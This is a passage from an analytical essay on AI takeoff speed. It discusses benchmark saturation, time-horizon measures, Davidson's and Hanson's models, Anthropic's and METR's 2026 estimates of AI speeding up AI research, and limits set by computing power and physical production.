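Even so, the scale doesn't account for all of the speed. Models went from 5 to 97.6 per cent, a gain of about 1,155 points, in 14 months. Chess computers, which gained 50 points a year, would have needed 23 years to improve as much against a fixed opponent. The comparison is loose, and the top of the scale is noisy. With about 41 problems left in the revised test, one more wrong answer would have lowered Astra's rating by about 130 points. But models gained points 20 times as fast as chess computers, and no plausible correction would make that rate ordinary.

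The 14 months also cover only a small part of the human range. A beginner would score nothing on Tier 4, and a professor who wrote one of its problems might fail most of those from other fields. In that time, models went from the edge of research-level problems to solving nearly all the ones on this test. Their progress through school and university mathematics had already taken years.

### Time horizons and combined indices

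Researchers can avoid the ceiling by measuring time horizons, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Tasks can always get longer, so the measure has no natural top. To see how it relates to a percentage score, suppose a model with a 50 per cent horizon of H hours completes a task of L hours with probability 1 / (1 + L/H), and that H doubles every six months:

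| Years passed | Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 89% |

The same three years of progress can look like an explosion when plotted as the horizon in hours, an S-curve when plotted as the success rate, or a straight line when each doubling of the horizon gets equal spacing. We can't tell from any of these shapes alone whether AI is accelerating. We would have to find that the doubling time is getting shorter, or agree on a unit that matters for some other reason, such as money saved.

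Combined indices also change shape because they pool many tests. Small gains on most tests can hide a large gain on one, and a test that models have nearly mastered can add little more to the index. When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the size of the improvement depended heavily on the measure. The figures below come partly from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

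| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |

The share of wrong answers in mathematics fell by a factor of seven, but someone who watched only the last index would have missed the improvement. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

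Scores also don't reflect gains in efficiency. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens (small chunks of text that models process) as its predecessor on the coding index, and OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per computer task instead of 75. Like the cost of an engine, efficiency can improve for years without changing the score, then suddenly make it worth switching from a person to a machine.

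### Uneven ability

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, depended heavily on how the testers set it up. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, but 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's models. So whether it had mastered the puzzles depends on how much help from the surrounding software is allowed. The adapted score is probably more relevant for forecasting the economy, since companies can adapt their software too. The standard score is better evidence of what a model can do in a setting nobody has prepared for it.

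Harder tests of the same subject can also give very different results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each problem. One system, Astra, solved 3 per cent of them, and the others solved none. AI systems had already settled several open problems by then, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. But companies announce only their successes, and they often don't disclose how much computing they used. The test result might have been much better with a larger budget, but it still helps distinguish what models could do on a small budget and without help from their best achievements.

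High scores on puzzles and mathematics are weak evidence that a machine can do ordinary paid work. A test with a single correct answer doesn't measure judgements such as which findings matter or whether a first attempt is good enough. EconoTimes noted that Astra's puzzle scores did not show whether it met the standard for economic work in OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which is closer to office work.

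Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and can't notice or repair its mistakes, it will finish 20 steps without an error 54 per cent of the time, and 50 steps only 22 per cent. A person who makes more mistakes but catches most of them can be more useful on a long project. This is one reason a model can be far above the human range on single questions but still within it on a week's work.

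A job usually combines many skills, and machines cross the human range in each at a different time. Suppose they take one year to cross it in each skill, but enter it in the last skill four years after the first. Crossing it for the whole job then takes five years, even though a test of any single skill would show a one-year crossing. Davidson's three-year estimate for takeoff is largely an estimate of such gaps between tasks. Fast crossings on individual benchmarks, even several in the same year, don't show how long those gaps will be.

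## What AI research has that brains and engines lacked

Early humans could not redesign their own brains or speed up the natural selection that enlarged them over millions of years. Engines came slightly closer to improving themselves. Steam pumps drained the mines that supplied their coal, and steam later powered the machine tools that cut engine parts, but people did all the designing.

AI can speed up the research that produces better AI by doing part of the work itself. This research feedback is the main reason to think a takeoff could be faster than either precedent suggests. Its strength depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make and how much of the work has to wait for computers, experiments or factories.

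### Training once, copying many times

It takes several years to raise another working horse and more than twenty to raise and educate another researcher. Once a developer has trained an AI, another copy needs only the computing power to run it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can run a huge number of copies.

The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an example of this in its summary of Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. Suppose a developer trains a system that can do everything a human researcher does, using 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months. That is about 10^25 operations a second. If one copy needs 10^16 operations a second to run, then a tenth of the same chips can run 100 million copies:

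0.1 × 10^25 / 10^16 = 10^8

The example then estimates how fast these copies would improve AI software. It assumes that 20,000 good human researchers double the software's efficiency every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time such a system exists, the easy discoveries will be gone, so the example uses a guess that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AIs would do that work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks, though the example gives the time as roughly a month.

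The result depends heavily on the guess about difficulty. If a doubling took 10,000 times as much work instead of 100 times, the same AIs would need four years. The example also assumes that 100 million researchers can share the work without losing efficiency. But many steps in research depend on the results of earlier ones. Copies of a single model would also probably share blind spots, so they might explore fewer ideas than an equal number of people.

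### When each gain is harder than the last

A simple model shows how feedback and difficulty work against each other. Suppose AI does all the AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency takes k times as much work as the one before. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k / 2

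If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take this long:

| Doubling | Months if k = 1.5 | Months if k = 2 | Months if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12 | 60.8 |
| All five | 37 | 60 | 158 |

In all three cases, each gain is harder than the last. With k at 1.5, progress still speeds up, because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the model then implies infinitely many doublings within 48 months, so it must break down before that. With k at 3, progress slows, and the fifth doubling takes five years even though 16 times as many AIs are working on it as on the first.

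Yudkowsky in effect used brain growth, a process with no researchers in it, to argue that k is low. Davidson's example also implies a value for k. If the work per doubling rises 100-fold over ten doublings, k is about 1.6 and progress speeds up. If it rises 100-fold over only six doublings, k is about 2.2 and progress slows down. A fairly small difference in a guess can therefore change whether to expect an explosion at all.

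The feedback is much weaker while people still do most of the research. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research effort and AI contributes 1. Doubling AI's contribution raises the total by about 1 per cent. Once AI also contributes 100 units, doubling its contribution raises the total by 50 per cent. The feedback can therefore exist for years before it has much effect, and then become important within a few doublings of AI's contribution.

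### Davidson's gap in computing power

Davidson's full model adds rising investment and better chips to this feedback. It ranks AI systems by effective computing power, the computing power used to train them adjusted for software improvements. Takeoff speed then depends largely on how much more effective computing power it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive work than one that can do 20 per cent of it.

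Nobody could measure this gap in 2023, so Davidson looked for limits on it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 10^24 operations. For human-level AI, it gives 10^35, the median from Open Philanthropy's earlier "biological anchors" model, which based several of its estimates on how much computation a human brain does. The gap could therefore be at most 11 or 12 factors of ten. Davidson subtracted three because the AI of the time seemed far from able to do a fifth of all jobs, which left nine.

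For the lower end of his range, Davidson compared human brains. Perhaps people of low ability can do 20 per cent of jobs and the ablest people can do nearly all of them. Judging by brain size and number of neurons, the difference between them is less than one factor of ten. But AI doesn't fail at the same jobs as people. Even in 2023 it could write a coherent, correctly spelled essay, which many people can't. A third comparison used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were about two factors of ten apart. Going from 20 to 100 per cent of jobs looked like a bigger step than that. Davidson settled on a range of one to nine factors of ten, with the most weight near four, or a 10,000-fold increase.

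Brain size is a weak basis for the lower end because it is a poor guide to intellect among healthy people. Comparing species also gives a small gap, since humans have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees (half an order of magnitude), and chimpanzees can do hardly any human jobs. But much of that difference in ability comes from culture, which language models already get from their training text, so the comparison may not apply to AI.

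The model's main result is Davidson's three-year estimate for takeoff. His best guess was that far superhuman AI would follow within another 1 to 12 months. The three-year figure depends heavily on the size of the gap. Early in his median scenario, effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. If that pace continued, with no extra feedback, a gap of one factor of ten would take one year to cross, four factors would take four years, and nine would take nine.

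The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. When Astral Codex Ten's author varied them, most changes moved the date of human-level AI, which was 2043 in the median scenario, but didn't remove the explosion. The explosion disappeared if adding more researchers hardly helped or if bottlenecks were severe. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers, but this test can't show that the model has the right structure. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test such models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models, and to compare their predictions with what happens.

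### Extrapolating from past growth

Hanson's forecast uses no information about AI. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a series of growth rates to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth thus became about 246 times faster with farming, then 144 times faster again with industry. Another speedup of similar size would make world output double every 9 to 16 days.

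He also placed brain growth at the start of the series. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy did. The ratios are strikingly similar, but there are only three of them, and brain size and economic output are different quantities.

The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time estimated for industry, which was 6.3 years. World output currently doubles about every 24 years. Using that figure, industry grew only 38 times as fast as farming, and the next doubling time would be between five weeks and nearly eight months. The pattern also doesn't explain what would cause the change. Hanson later proposed that computer copies of human minds would cause it, because an economy could then add workers as fast as it could build machines to run them.

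*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extrapolates research effort instead of output. It estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year, AI's grows by at least 2,000 per cent, which multiplies it by 21. If people start by contributing 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1, the total rises from 101 to 125 after one year, 549 after two and about 9,400 after three.

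They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would only have to be about ten times faster than it is now, which is possible even if research has steeply diminishing returns. If the speed of progress rose with the square root of research effort, a hundredfold increase in effort would be enough.

Their growth rate for AI comes from several trends. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another threefold. Some of these figures are rough. The 90 per cent interval for growth in training computing power from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, and the figure for later improvements is an informal estimate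 from Anthropic.

A bigger problem is converting these gains into an amount of research labour, because adding human and AI effort together treats them as interchangeable. If AI can't yet judge which experiment is worth running, research may still have to wait for the same few people, even with a thousand times as much AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect fields that depend mostly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

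### How much AI research AI already does

Forecasters no longer have to rely entirely on such models, because AI companies have started publishing figures on their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This estimate relies on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

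Claude's share would have a modest direct effect. If people led 74 units of work and Claude led 26, the company would get about 35 per cent more done than it would from the people's work alone. The figure leaves out Claude's help on work that people led, which may matter more, and it doesn't show whether Claude led important projects or routine ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

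Infobae reported more dramatic figures for code from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The percentage becomes a poor measure of progress as it nears 100. If engineers typed as much code themselves as before, an AI share of 90 per cent would mean ten times the total output, and a share of 98 per cent would mean 50 times.

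More code does not mean proportionally more research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked out what an earlier figure from Anthropic implied. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors had merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. His simplest formula is:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

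If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The formula assumes that the new code is as useful as the old and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

Kwa then considers why the true figure could be lower. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, by a factor of about 1.8, the productivity gain falls to around 2. Researchers may also write programs of little value because writing them now takes so little effort. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

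Asking researchers how much faster they have become is not a reliable alternative. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was a fourfold gain in output. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

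Code and surveys don't measure research judgement well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems could reproduce about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But rerunning somebody else's experiment doesn't require deciding what to study. Another Anthropic test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. This test comes closer to measuring research judgement, but Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found in November 2026 that they still relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

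### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence of research feedback would be faster improvement in the models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for it. They analysed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

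The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analyses the data in other ways, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Separate data also suggest a speedup. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast.

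Factors other than AI may also have sped up progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

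Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

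Even solid evidence that AI had doubled the pace of research wouldn't establish an explosion, because if AI then added nothing more, progress would simply continue at twice the old rate. In the model with k at 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Evidence of something similar would have to show the pace continuing to rise by more than extra chips and staff can explain. One year of data with such a wide interval can't settle that. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, partly because the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

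### How much extra research labour can buy

AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, because people have to test new ideas by training models. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for a training run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, and even if AI makes them instantaneous, it still takes four weeks.

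Recent estimates of how much this matters differ widely. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of progress = (speed of research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, researchers must work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written a few months earlier, guessed fivefold, and took the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about eightfold. Anthropic thought that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research put that at about fortyfold and was very sceptical of it. If the relation has the same form in each case, the estimates imply:

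| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, used by Kwa | 3.5 times | 3.5 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2.7 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 2.2 times as fast |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.5 times as fast |

These are judgements, but they can be compared with Anthropic's data. On Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's 2.8-fold gain in researcher productivity makes progress 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. The later 45-fold rise in code would make researchers 6.7 times as productive and progress 2.8 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. The models METR examined may not yet reflect the newest code, and Anthropic may have changed how it counts code. But much of the extra code probably adds little to research.

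Computing power also changes the earlier feedback model, in which doubling software efficiency doubled the speed of research, so progress accelerated whenever k was below 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same doubling makes research at most 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if k is below 1.46, so in the case where k is 1.5, it slows down slightly instead of exploding.

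That calculation holds the stock of chips fixed, but Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast. Even if feedback is too weak to sustain an explosion on its own, it could still add a lot to the growth that investors are paying for, as long as they can keep buying enough chips and electricity.

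Researchers can also partly get around a shortage of computing power by testing ideas on small models, choosing experiments more carefully, or working on software that needs little testing. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is better evidence about the near future than any general formula, but it doesn't cover the much larger speed-ups in Davidson's scenario.

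Physical work is harder to avoid. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would need centuries to build the coal, steel, aluminium and microchip industries before they could start on the aircraft. A very capable AI might design robots to do the building, but people would have to make the first robots in existing factories.

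Davidson represents such limits with a number that measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Zero would mean fairly easy replacement, and lower numbers mean tighter bottlenecks. He chose −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. At that setting, if cognitive labour and everything else count equally, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour raises output about 2.3-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it 3.3-fold, close to the model's fourfold limit. To get beyond that limit, people or machines have to build more chip factories, power stations and laboratories.
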